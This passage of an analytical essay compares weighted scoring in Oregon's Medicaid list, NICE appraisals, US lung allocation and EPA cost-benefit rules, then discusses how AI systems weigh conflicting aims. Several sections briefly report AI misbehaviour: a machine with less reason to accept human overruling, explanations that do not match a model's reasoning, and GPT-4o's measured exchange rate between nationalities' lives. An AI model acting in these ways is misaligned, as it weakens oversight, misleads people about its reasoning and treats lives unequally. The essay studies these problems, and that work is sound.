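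Federal lawyers raised a different objection. They thought the public's answers might reflect prejudice against disabled people, which would conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The commission had to remove the survey results, and the federal government would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, so the commissioners had to rely more on their own judgment. The dispute was still going in 2024, when the testimony *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* cited the federal rejection letter of August 1992 in support of a state bill against a similar measure.

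In 2006 the commission returned to a formula, this time with weights for nine new categories:

score = category weight × sum of impacts × effectiveness × need for treatment

The category weights run from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for "inconsequential care". The impacts include lost years of healthy life, suffering and effects on other people. Cost only breaks ties. The State of Oregon says it uses weights because not every service in the first category is more important than every service in the second. Suppose two diseases always require medical care, so the last factor is 1 for both. A treatment for the first, a chronic disease, scores 2,250 if it has a category weight of 75, impacts of 10 and an effectiveness of 3. A treatment for the second, a fatal disease, has a category weight of only 40 but scores 2,400 if it has impacts of 15 and an effectiveness of 4. Because the factors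 are multiplied, a treatment that doesn't work scores zero however serious the disease is.

DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on Oregon's plan, credit it with extending coverage to about 1.5 million people. The savings were modest, since the treatments the state funded cost about 90% as much as the whole list. Much of the expensive care ranked high, and the federal government was reluctant to let the state cut further.

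### Buying years of health in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service, also compares cost with benefit, but it assesses one treatment at a time. It measures benefit in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which combine the length of life gained with the effect on quality of life (NICE, 2026). One QALY is a year in full health or two years at a quality of 0.5.

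Suppose a new medicine costs £96,000 more per patient than the current treatment and has these effects:

| | Years of life | Quality | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current treatment | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| New medicine | 10 | 0.7 | 7 |

The medicine adds 3 QALYs at £32,000 each. (We leave out NICE's discounting of later costs and benefits.) To get an additive score, we multiply the extra QALYs by the most the health service will pay for one, then subtract the extra cost. With a limit of £30,000 per QALY the medicine scores −£6,000, and with a limit of £35,000 it scores £9,000. The price limit is therefore a weight, and it determines whether the medicine is worth buying.

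NICE gives extra weight to medicines for severe illness. Under rules introduced in 2022, it multiplies the QALYs gained from a new medicine by 1.2 if patients on the current treatment lose at least 12 QALYs compared with similar people without the disease, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 18. The extra weight can also apply if patients lose a large enough share of their expected QALYs. If people of the same age could normally expect 18 QALYs, the patients in our example lose 14. The medicine's 3 QALYs then count as 3.6, and its cost falls to about £26,700 per QALY.

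Quality-of-life figures come from surveys, and committees judge the evidence on each medicine. The government sets the price limit, which is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for standard appraisals, up from £20,000 to £30,000 before April 2026. NICE said it couldn't make the change until the Secretary of State directed it to. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a higher range of £100,000 to £300,000 because treatments for very small groups of patients are hard to develop and test, so the same gain in health can justify several times as much spending.

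NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects the higher range to add three to five more. Our medicine at £32,000 could benefit because it was above the old range but is within the new one.

Disabled people and their advocates object that the QALY gives less value to extending their lives. Suppose treatment would give two patients ten more years each, one in full health and the other with a lifelong disability that lowers her quality score to 0.6. The first gains 10 QALYs and the second gains 6. At £30,000 a QALY, treating the first patient is worth up to £300,000 and treating the second only £180,000, though she may value her life just as much.

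Defenders of the QALY reply that NICE assesses a medicine for everyone with a particular condition rather than comparing individual patients like this, so if it approves a pneumonia drug, disabled patients can have it too. A low quality score also leaves more room for improvement. Raising the second patient's quality from 0.6 to 1 for ten years would gain her 4 QALYs, but the first patient couldn't make such a gain.

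This reply works for pneumonia but is weaker for a condition that disables nearly every patient. A medicine that lengthened those patients' lives without improving their health would produce fewer QALYs than one that gave other people the same number of years in full health. The severity weight can make up for this, but only for patients who qualify. At a weight of 1.7, 6 QALYs count as 10.2. We could instead count every added year as a full year, but then ten years of severe pain would score as highly as ten comfortable years for the same patient.

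The 2026 increase had little to do with these objections. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* notes that NICE had not formally raised the range since its founding in 1999. NICE said the new range was meant to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy. Neither aim shows that a year of health has become more valuable, though both may be good reasons for a government to pay more for medicines.

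The increase could reduce the nation's health. Suppose the health service could gain a QALY for £15,000 by spending more on nurses. The £96,000 for our medicine would then buy 6.4 QALYs if spent on nurses, instead of the 3 gained from the medicine. The effect depends on whether the government provides extra money or expects hospitals to find it in their budgets. For now, the higher range applies only to technology appraisals, which mostly cover medicines, not to NICE's clinical guidelines.

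### Sharing out donated lungs

The US score for allocating lungs is close to the additive rule the council used. Until March 2023, the system sorted patients into ordered groups, such as those within 250 nautical miles who shared the donor's blood type, and then ranked them within each group. The new system rates each patient from 0 to 100% on eight criteria and adds up the weighted ratings. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, gives the original weights and the ones in force since 7 May 2026 in its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

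| Criterion | Original weight | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
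| Close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Some of the ratings follow a curve. The urgency rating, for example, depends on how many of the next 365 days a patient can expect to live without a transplant. Under the current weights, a drop from 300 days to 270 adds about half a point to the patient's score, while a drop from 60 days to 30 adds 4.4 points.

The weights came partly from what people in the field already did or wanted. OPTN cites a 2020 survey of the transplant community and a "revealed preference" study, which looked for scores that would approximate existing policy. Valapour reports that rounds of such analysis gave a 15% weight to patients' biology and 20% to patient access, which covers children and past donors. Policymakers then asked for simulations before choosing the weights for urgency, survival after transplant and distance.

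The official guide from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, works through score calculations for imaginary patients. They include a 16-year-old who can expect to live 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant and a 69-year-old who can expect to live only 200.

| Points for | 16-year-old | 69-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.17 | 3.23 |
| Survival after transplant | 21.34 | 16.42 |
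| Blood type, antibodies and height | 14.11 | 3.42 |
| Being under 18 | 18.89 | 0 |
| Having donated an organ | 0 | 4.72 |
| Distance | 13.14 | 12.89 |
| **Total** | **67.64** | **40.69** |

The teenager ranks far higher despite being in much less danger. Even if the older patient had only hours to live, full marks for urgency would raise the total to just 61.07, if nothing else changed. There is a reason for some of this gap. The teenager's antibodies rule out all but one donor in a million, so another chance may never come. But the largest single difference is the 18.89 points for being under 18. (These two patients differ too much in height to need the same lungs, but the arithmetic would be the same for two who did.)

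The first problem was that transplants fell within three months for patients with blood type O, who can take lungs only from type O donors. Patients with other blood types can take type O lungs too. In September 2023 the network changed how the score rated blood types but kept their weight of 5 points. Type O patients cannot take lungs from about half of all donors. On the curve that the score uses for height and antibodies, this would earn them only 9% of the 5 points, or about 0.45. The corrected scale gave them all 5.

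*Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) compared the year before the new score with the year after it. A "patient year" here is one patient waiting for one year.

| For every 100 patient years | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 281 | 327 |
| Patients who died or became too sick for a transplant | 24 | 17 |

After the correction, the transplant rate for type O patients returned to about its earlier level. This is encouraging, but other things may have changed between the two years, and Weiss and Hawkins warn that their results are early. They also found that lungs travelled further, and that the number of patients whose doctors asked for an exception to the normal score rose from 169 to 307.

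In October 2025 HRSA reported that more lungs had been going to patients out of the official order since the new score began. OPTN's board thought simpler logistics would help. In November it used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15, and cut the other weights in proportion. It also replaced the distance scale, so the effect of distance grew by more than the change in weight suggests. By the published formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to score about 1.25 points less than one 400 nautical miles away, and now scores 9 points less.

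To put this in terms of urgency, suppose the closer patient is certain to survive the year without a transplant, and the two are otherwise alike. Under the old formulas, the more distant patient ranked first if she could expect to live fewer than about 275 of the next 365 days. Now she ranks first only if she can expect to live fewer than about 102 days.

Many patients and doctors opposed the change. In a letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) cites modelling that predicted more deaths on the waiting list, especially among patients who are hard to match. It also says the network's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change. In the public comments that OPTN published, one commenter argues that hospitals were already skipping patients less often, and another that the reform trades fairness for convenience. The board argues that an official order does little good if hospitals don't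 follow it. The change took effect in May 2026 and expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent.

A study of liver allocation instead showed policymakers the results of many possible rules before they chose one. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how Bertsimas and colleagues used historical US records to simulate hundreds of rules. One ranked patients across the country by medical urgency, minus a penalty for distance. For each rule, the researchers recorded results including total deaths, regional differences in access and how far livers travelled. They then narrowed the rules to the Pareto set and left the choice to policymakers.

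Each of these rules still ranks patients by a formula, so somebody has to choose how large the distance penalty should be. But that choice is easier to judge when we can see how many deaths and how much regional inequality it leads to. Suppose one rule would cause 40 more deaths a year than another but halve the differences between regions. People can argue about that trade-off more easily than about whether a weight should be 10 or 15. The method depends on the simulation being accurate, and it leaves out any harm that nobody thought to record.

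### Turning deaths into dollars

US agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1981, when President Reagan issued an executive order requiring it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converts deaths into dollars by using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

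Nobody has to say what their own life is worth. Most people would give everything they had to escape certain death, but they accept small risks for a higher wage or a cheaper car, and economists can use those choices to estimate the figure. It is a weight like any other:

net benefit = value of a statistical life × deaths prevented + other benefits − costs

Agencies choose the dollar value they assign to a statistical life, and administrations have disagreed about it. The news article *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* says that the EPA lowered this value by about 11% between 2004 and 2008.

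Rules against fine particles (PM2.5), which people can breathe deep into their lungs, scored very well under this method. According to Planet Detroit, the Biden administration estimated that one proposed rule would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths. At $10 million per death, preventing them would count as a benefit of up to $45 billion, before adding any other benefits. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports an estimate of up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent on reducing these particles.

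The EPA recently objected to putting dollar values on some health benefits because the estimates were uncertain, whereas people who think life is priceless object to any such figure. The agency's analysis of a rule for gas turbines, published on 12 January 2026, gave no dollar value to the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, quotes the agency's complaint that earlier analyses had given the public "false precision and confidence". The agency said it would keep measuring emissions and return to dollar values once it trusted the modelling.

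According to headlines, the EPA would stop considering lives saved. The agency denies this, and its spokeswoman told the Times that "not monetizing does not equal not considering". The law may allow the EPA to consider lives saved without putting a dollar value on them. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at the law firm Bracewell who used to run the EPA's air office, says that agencies must consider both costs and benefits but don't have to do so in any particular way (Bracewell, 2026).

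An effect without a price counts as zero in the total, even if the agency describes it in the text or gives health great weight elsewhere. Suppose a rule would cost $50 million a year and prevent ten deaths. If the agency values each prevented death at $10 million, the rule has a net benefit of $50 million. If the agency puts no price on the deaths, the rule has a net cost of $50 million, because the total includes only the cost of compliance.

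Uncertainty doesn't justify the zero. If the rule might prevent 2 to 20 deaths, its benefits are between $20 million and $200 million, and zero is outside that range. An agency worried about false precision could publish the whole range. Resources for the Future makes a similar point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, that regulatory analysis has always had to deal with uncertainty. A 2024 analysis of tighter emissions limits for the turbines had estimated these health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year.

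The agency could better defend its method by citing philosophers who deny that lives and money can be measured on the same scale. It could report that the rule costs $50 million and prevents ten deaths, and ask officials whether preventing a death is worth $5 million. They could answer without first setting a price on life. But they would need to know how many deaths the rule would prevent, which a figure for tons of emissions doesn't show. Great Lakes Now similarly complains that officials no longer have a clear way to compare health benefits with costs.

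### What publishing the weights achieved

Publishing a score made mistakes easier to find. Oregon's commissioners could see crooked teeth ranked above serious diseases, and the lung network corrected its blood-type scale within seven months of launch. Publishing the formulas also lets outsiders calculate the effect of a change, as we did with the 600 extra miles. The weights alone would have been misleading, because most of that effect came from the new scale.

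Public bodies also drew more criticism when they scored openly than when they decided quietly. Oregon provoked a national argument by stating which treatments it wouldn't cover, while other states had removed thousands of people from Medicaid with little protest. Even when the scoring was open, governments could still change the weights for reasons unrelated to how much the effects matter, as England's higher price limit shows.

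The published formulas were only part of each method. Oregon's commissioners reordered treatments by hand, NICE's committees use their judgment, and doctors can ask for exceptions to the lung score. These adjustments may have prevented bad decisions, but they make it harder to tell whether a good result came from the weights or from the people who overrode them.

Results can show that a score does what its designers wanted. If fewer patients die while waiting for lungs, that is good evidence that the new system gets lungs to people who need them, but it doesn't show whether being under 18 should earn 18.89 points. Even the blood-type correction relied on a moral judgment. The data showed that type O patients had a worse chance of a transplant, but people had to decide that a difference due to biology was unfair and how many points would correct it.

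## Whether a machine should follow a single score

Doctors can ask for an exception when the lung score ranks a patient too low, but a self-driving car chooses a path many times a second, with nobody checking each choice. Its designers must therefore decide beforehand how it will weigh safety against speed, usually by building a score.

### One reward from several aims

Designers often train machines by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most of a number called the *reward*. If the designers have several aims, they usually give each aim its own reward and add these up:

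R = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

This is the additive rule again, where rᵢ is the reward on aim i and wᵢ is its weight. JEREMY worked on the same principle, but it only gave advice, which the user could ignore.

Software that plans a car's path does much the same with penalties. As Wang describes it, the planner considers many possible paths at each moment, gives each one a penalty score for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and takes the path with the lowest weighted sum. Engineers adjust the weights until the car behaves well in test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights reflect a defensible view of who should bear which risks.

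The weights in a machine's score have moral consequences. In a hypothetical case, a car is behind a cyclist. Waiting would delay the passenger by 20 seconds, and overtaking carries a one-in-ten-million chance of killing the cyclist. If the score subtracts 1 for each second of delay and w for a death, the car overtakes when w is below 200 million, which is equivalent to about six years of delay. If the designers counted a death as 40 lost years and a second of delay as one lost second, w would be about 1.26 billion, and the car would accept a delay of up to about two minutes rather than overtake.

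Companies train language models in a related way. People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second program scores highly. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a high score on one aim can then hide a serious failure on another. Some developers train models on written principles instead, but *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that this doesn't avoid weighting. A principle such as "be helpful and harmless" doesn't specify what to do when the two conflict, so the model picks up a weighting in training that even its designers can't easily inspect.

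### What weights can't select

Suppose we score three policies on two aims:

| Policy | First aim | Second aim | Total with weights w and 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or more, and B does when w is 0.5 or less. So no weights select C, even though neither A nor B is at least as good as C on both aims. If C scored 6 on each aim, it would win whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6.

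On a graph with one aim on each axis, the straight line from A to B passes through (5, 5). Weighted sums can pick out policies on or beyond that line, but never one short of it, such as (4, 4). More generally, Bao and colleagues state that linear weights can't recover policies in the parts of the Pareto set that curve inwards.

Missing C matters less if the machine may randomise. Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of 5 on each aim, which is better than C. If the machine makes the same choice thousands of times and only the averages matter, we lose nothing by missing C. But if it makes the choice once, and the two aims are the welfare of Ann and of Ben, the coin always leaves one of them with nothing, whereas C gives each of them 4.

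We can also keep a single score and change the scale. If we give each aim a weight of 1 and take the square root of each level before adding, A and B each score about 3.16 and C scores 4. Multiplying the levels also selects C, which scores 16 while A and B score 0. The example is therefore an objection to adding raw levels, not to single scores in general.

### Keeping the aims apart

A designer who distrusts weights can have the machine compute only the Pareto set. In the example, the set contains all three policies, so it doesn't narrow the choice. A Pareto set can also fail to settle choices that nobody finds difficult. Wang imagines a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are in the Pareto set because neither is better in every respect.

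Lexical priority does determine what the machine should do. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suggest, for example, that an AI system could give the instructions of the company running it strict priority over those of its users. The designer has to choose which aim comes first, and then any difference on that aim, however tiny, decides the choice. Ignoring small differences can lead to cyclic preferences. Suppose we treat a gap of less than 1 on the first aim as a tie, and three policies score (10, 0), (9.4, 1) and (8.8, 2) on the two aims. The second policy beats the first and the third beats the second, because each pair ties on the first aim and the later policy does better on the other. But the first beats the third, because it scores 1.2 more on the first aim.

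With *constraints*, the designer sets a minimum for some aims and then maximises the rest. If each aim must reach at least 3, only policy C qualifies, and no weights on the raw levels could have selected it. If the minimum is 5, no policy qualifies. Somebody has to set the minimum and decide what the machine should do when no option meets it. Bao and colleagues would put hard limits on safety, legality and privacy first, then have the system ask for missing information, refuse to answer or refer the case to a person.

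Asking a question can be a useful middle option between refusing a request and complying with it. In one example, a security expert asks a language model for code to analyse a system's weaknesses. A model trained on a single score for both helpfulness and safety may refuse or comply unsafely, when it could have asked whether she had permission to test the system.

### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

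Wang thinks these methods share a deeper fault, which he calls the *Identification Problem*. He argues that, unlike people, a machine built to find the best option can't tell equally good options from incommensurable ones.

A single score can't represent incommensurable options, and Pareto methods can't distinguish them from equally good ones. Suppose a shopper can have 3 apples and 4 oranges, or 1 apple and 7 oranges. The Pareto set contains both bundles whether she finds them equally good or incommensurable, so a machine can't use it to tell which is true. We could test this by adding a fourth apple to the first bundle. If she found the original bundles equally good, she would now prefer the first, but if she found them incommensurable, she might still prefer neither.

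Some programs record how evenly they spread their probabilities over the available actions. A program can spread them evenly because it lacks information or because the options are equally good, so an even split does not always mean the choice is hard.

Wang describes three kinds of harm. Even if ethicists all agree that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct, a machine that always ranks one option higher fails to match their values. (He exempts pure utilitarianism and strict lexical rules, which leave no such gaps.) People may also distrust a machine that treats no choice as hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had chosen between his mother and the Free French without difficulty. And machines that learn from our choices may misinterpret them. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come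 to prefer it after long thought, and the booking looks the same in each case.

Benavoli and colleagues add that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently next time, and a machine that assumes she can rank everything will treat her as irrational. Earlier research on the same kind of model found that a machine has less reason to let a person overrule it if it is sure what she wants and treats her as irrational. So it could matter a good deal whether we let people answer "I can't say".

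Wang's remedy is an *ensemble* of scoring functions with slightly different weights. The machine takes an option if it scores best under every function, and otherwise the choice is hard. Suppose the car's designers allow any penalty from 100 million to 400 million for a death, which gives overtaking the cyclist a penalty between 10 and 40. With a delay of 5 seconds, waiting scores better under every function, and with a delay of 45 seconds, overtaking does. With 20 seconds the functions give different answers, and they still do with 25, so slightly strengthening the case for overtaking doesn't settle the choice. A set of weights can represent a gap between two careers in the same way.

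The remedy weakens Wang's claim that optimisers are inherently unable to identify hard choices, since each member of the ensemble is an ordinary optimiser. But it will report a hard choice even when a shopper is indifferent between two bundles that score differently on each of two aims. Such bundles can tie at no more than one weight, so an ensemble with a range of weights will never rate them equally good.

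The ensemble also doesn't distinguish a gap from ignorance, since an engineer who didn't know the correct weight for a death could build the same one. Wang says his version differs because it assumes that no single weighting is correct. But that is the designer's assumption, and the machine's output doesn't confirm it.

Language models complicate the question because they can generate long discussions of hard choices, including statements that a choice is hard. Wang replies that a model recommending Lisbon is predicting text and has no stake in the holiday, and that no study has shown a model distinguishing incommensurable options from equal ones. In practice, models may miss many kinds of hard cases. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information. By their standard, 13.7% of the 364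 answers handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. They present this as a demonstration on a small set, and many of the prompts called for more facts, which is a different problem from incommensurability.

### Could a machine resolve one?

Wang also doubts that a machine could resolve a hard choice once it had found one. By "resolve" he means coming to prefer an option by thinking it over, without learning new facts. Sartre's student, for example, changes his priorities if he decides after much thought that he is a fighter first and a son second. A machine can toss a coin or switch to a single set of weights, but on Wang's definition this only picks an option without resolving the choice.

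Wang says no known technology lets machines revise their aims as we revise ours. Some programs modify their own rewards, but they follow higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes. He is describing current technology and doesn't claim to prove that this can't change.

It isn't clear that we should want a machine to be free to reorder its own aims. It might end up with aims we reject, and we might have more trouble explaining what it did. We may also think that only people should decide some trade-offs that affect people. Wang suggests, however, that if we ever hold machines accountable for hard choices, they would need to resolve those choices, because a random pick doesn't come from the machine's own aims. He calls this a big "if" and doesn't take a position.

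For many choices we can do without resolution. Wang himself thinks it is fine to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona.

### Handing the choice to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and pass them to us. In a sentence Wang quotes, she says a machine facing one should "halt its processing and await human input". As far as the options themselves are concerned, she thinks a coin toss is always allowed when we are uncertain, when the options can't be compared, or when a vague word leaves the answer open, but never when the options are on a par.

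Her reason is that people can make one of these options better by committing themselves to it, as Sartre's student might commit himself to his mother. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her view, from a February 2025 talk, that a machine can't do this for us. A machine might predict that a woman would commit herself to a partner called Harry. But if it acts on the prediction and she never commits, it is acting on a value she doesn't have.

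Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which Chang and a team of engineers and philosophers are building simplified versions of such a system. One, designed to help with recruitment, would alert the hiring committee when it finds two candidates on a par. The committee members would then say what matters most in that case, and their answer would shape both the decision and the program's later behaviour.

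Suppose the weight on experience ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and one candidate scores 8 for experience and 2 for originality, while another scores 2 and 8. The program classes this as a hard choice, and the committee picks the experienced candidate, which fits only weights of 0.5 or more on experience. The program could then narrow its range to 0.5 to 0.6. If the next pair score (8, 2) and (2, 7.5), the old range would have produced another hard choice, but under the new one the experienced candidate wins at every weight. This saves the committee time, though one decision may be too little evidence for narrowing the range. The committee may have meant to commit itself only to that person, or to experience in that job, and not to favour experience from then on.

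Wang makes several criticisms of Chang's chapter:

- It doesn't say which kinds of AI it is about, and it ignores the ability of language models to describe hard choices.
- It doesn't explain why machines must recognise hard choices, when we have long let simpler programs decide things for us without asking this of them.
- Stopping for human input would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could be dangerous.
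- It defines hard choices by the reasons an agent has, and no existing machine responds to reasons.

The Oxford project partly answers the first criticism, since it lists recruitment as a use for rule-based programs and is also designing an app in which a language model helps people think through their own choices. Chang also has a fair reply to the last criticism, since in her design people respond to the reasons and the machine only has to detect when to call them.

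The point about speed is more serious, because the car has to respond to the cyclist before any passenger could weigh the options, while a hiring committee can wait a week. People could still make the hard choice in advance by comparing several planning rules in simulation, as Bertsimas and colleagues did with rules for allocating livers. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise look for such dilemmas in a system's design and training as well as its use.

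*Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, takes its headline from Chang's warning that on the present course "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment". A one-year project with toy models can't test such a broad claim.

### The defence of a single score

A machine has to do something, even if it only waits. If it chooses policy A over policy B, it acts as if the first aim had a weight of at least 0.5. Defenders of single scores conclude that we can't avoid weights, so we should choose them carefully and write them down. This argument supports the council's stated weights, and it is stronger for a machine that makes millions of choices, because small inconsistencies can add up to many avoidable deaths.

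Spizzirri rejects single scores but concedes that a machine with a Pareto set must eventually rely on hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale.

Choices reveal less than the defence implies. If a machine chooses policy C over A and B, no linear weights on the raw levels fit its choice. The ethicists' four verdicts in MedEthEx didn't fit any weights either. Even when some weights fit, a single choice is usually consistent with a wide range of them. Showing that a machine acts as if one death were as bad as 200 million seconds of delay also doesn't show that this is the right weighting.

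### Whether any weighting could be correct

Spizzirri makes a more radical claim, taken from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights. His example is an online service that must balance free expression, users' safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. He calls it indefensible to assign weights to these and maximise the sum.

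He says this follows if Berlin is right, and gives little argument against the rival explanations. If hard choices come from ignorance, the designers should estimate the correct weighting. If hard choices come from vagueness, as Broome thinks, a designer who keeps to one acceptable precise definition of "better" never makes a choice that is definitely wrong.

Even if there are real gaps, the lack of a single correct weighting doesn't make all weightings equally arbitrary. Designing a service that gives users' safety no weight would be a mistake on anyone's view. If the permissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, then 0.9 is wrong, and a designer who picks 0.5 has picked a permissible weight. To show that the designer acted indefensibly, Spizzirri would need to show that it is wrong to settle a gap arbitrarily. Chang believes this about options on a par, but Wang doesn't believe it about all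 hard choices.

Spizzirri's other main argument, which doesn't depend on incommensurability, is that any fixed statement of values goes out of date as machines change the world. For example, designers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If it later became able to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer, "transparency" would cover two different things. This is a good reason to keep revising what we ask of machines, but it applies to written principles and lists of constraints as much as to weights. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor.

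### Weighing the theories themselves

A designer may be unsure whether to trust utilitarians or defenders of prohibitions. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider giving each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is right, and adding up the theories' scores:

R = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Wᵢ is that theory's score for the action.

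Suppose a lie would save a life. We have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which scores the lie +1, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids lying, which scores it −1. Telling the truth scores 0 on both. Weighted by credence, the lie scores 0.2, so the machine should lie. If we express the second theory in units a tenth the size, it scores the lie −10, the total becomes −3.4, and the machine should tell the truth, even though the moral claims of both theories are unchanged. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten had the same effect, but there we could at least imagine comparing Ann's well-being with Ben's. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that theories as different as these may have no common scale.

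They propose instead that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, and try two ways to achieve this. In *Nash voting*, each theory gets an equal budget of votes to use on actions over time, and the program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence. A theory may use its whole budget on an action it ranks only slightly above the others, so an action that no theory ranks first can't win, even if it is a good compromise. A theory also gains no extra influence when the choice matters more according to that theory.

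In *variance voting*, the program subtracts each theory's average score and divides by how widely its scores vary. If the only choice is whether to lie, one theory then scores lying +1 and not lying −1, and the other does the reverse, whatever their original units. Lying wins by 0.2 to −0.2. Once the program has fixed the divisors, the method is a weighted sum again. With equal credences, it would select a compromise at (6, 6) over (10, 0) and (0, 10), but never one at (4, 4).

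Variance voting can make a machine's everyday choices depend, oddly, on how often it meets emergencies. The program divides each theory's scores by a measure of how widely they vary across all the situations the machine meets. If the machine starts to meet emergencies in which the stakes are enormous according to one theory, the divisor for that theory grows, and the theory loses influence over everyday choices, such as whether to tell a small lie.

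Ecoffet and Lehman tested these methods only in simple simulated dilemmas, and they point out that theorems about voting show that no solution can be perfect. Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule without random choices must have a dictator, sometimes ignore a unanimous preference, or sometimes let an irrelevant option change the result.

In 2019 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that machines making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain or incomplete rankings of outcomes. He based this on theorems about populations. Philosophers have shown that no consistent ranking of populations can satisfy every principle on certain short lists, such as lists that rule out the repugnant conclusion. A machine that ranks all outcomes by one function must therefore violate some principle that most people accept.

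These theorems count against any complete ranking, including one a person makes without numbers. A machine that leaves some populations unranked avoids this problem, but the theorems don't help it if it has to choose between two of those populations.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what kind of moral judgment a reward is supposed to express. Metanormative theory studies what moral and other normative judgments have in common. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish judgments of good and bad, which come in degrees and allow a neutral middle, from judgments of right and wrong, which do neither. A reward comes in degrees, so it resembles a judgment of good and bad. Even if a designer gives a wrong act a large penalty, enough benefit can outweigh that penalty, as with the council's promise.

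Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss whether a response is fitting. Giving money to a medical charity because people are dying is a fitting response, but giving because most doctors have brown eyes is not. A reward that depends only on the gift would be the same in both cases. That may not matter for a single gift, but a machine that had learned to respond to eye colour would give to the wrong causes elsewhere. They also observe that if we asked the machine to justify the gift, it could say only that it had maximised its reward.

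### Exchange rates in language models

Language models may behave as if they gave outcomes weights that nobody chose. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, much as health researchers turn paired comparisons into a scale. These utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a rate that no developer is likely to have specified.

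This result has the same weakness as the Moral Machine's forced choices. Wang objects that economic studies of language models generally assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they can't detect cases where neither is true. A model that leans slightly towards one country's name whenever it has no better basis for choosing could produce a large and orderly exchange rate.

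Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that the preferences they measured in leading models shifted considerably with the format of the question. If a rate of ten to one becomes two to one when we reword the question, the model has no single score on the matter, and we can't predict what it will do from either figure. We have better reason to think a rate will affect what the model does if it stays about the same when the wording and order change, and still appears when the model may answer "neither".

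### A test

Recruitment would be a good place to test the two sides, because committees have time to think. We could take several hundred pairs of candidates that are hard for an ensemble to rank, and ask several committees to compare them with full information about each candidate. We would then improve one candidate in each pair slightly and ask again. We would fit weights to half of each committee's answers and try to predict the other half.

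If one set of weights predicts every committee's answers well, and small improvements settle close cases, then the machine could have used those weights from the start, and stopping to ask wasted time. If each committee's answers fit different weights, and small improvements rarely change anyone's mind, Chang's proposal looks better, because one committee's weights couldn't replace another's decision. But ignorance could also produce that pattern, so the committees should next exchange reasons and decide again. If their answers then converged, that would suggest there was a correct answer that some had missed.

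We could also tell some committees that the program had settled their hard cases by tossing a coin. If they were content with the results, there would be little reason to interrupt them with such cases. For cars, people would have to judge whole planning rules in simulation, because they can't deliberate over each encounter with a cyclist.
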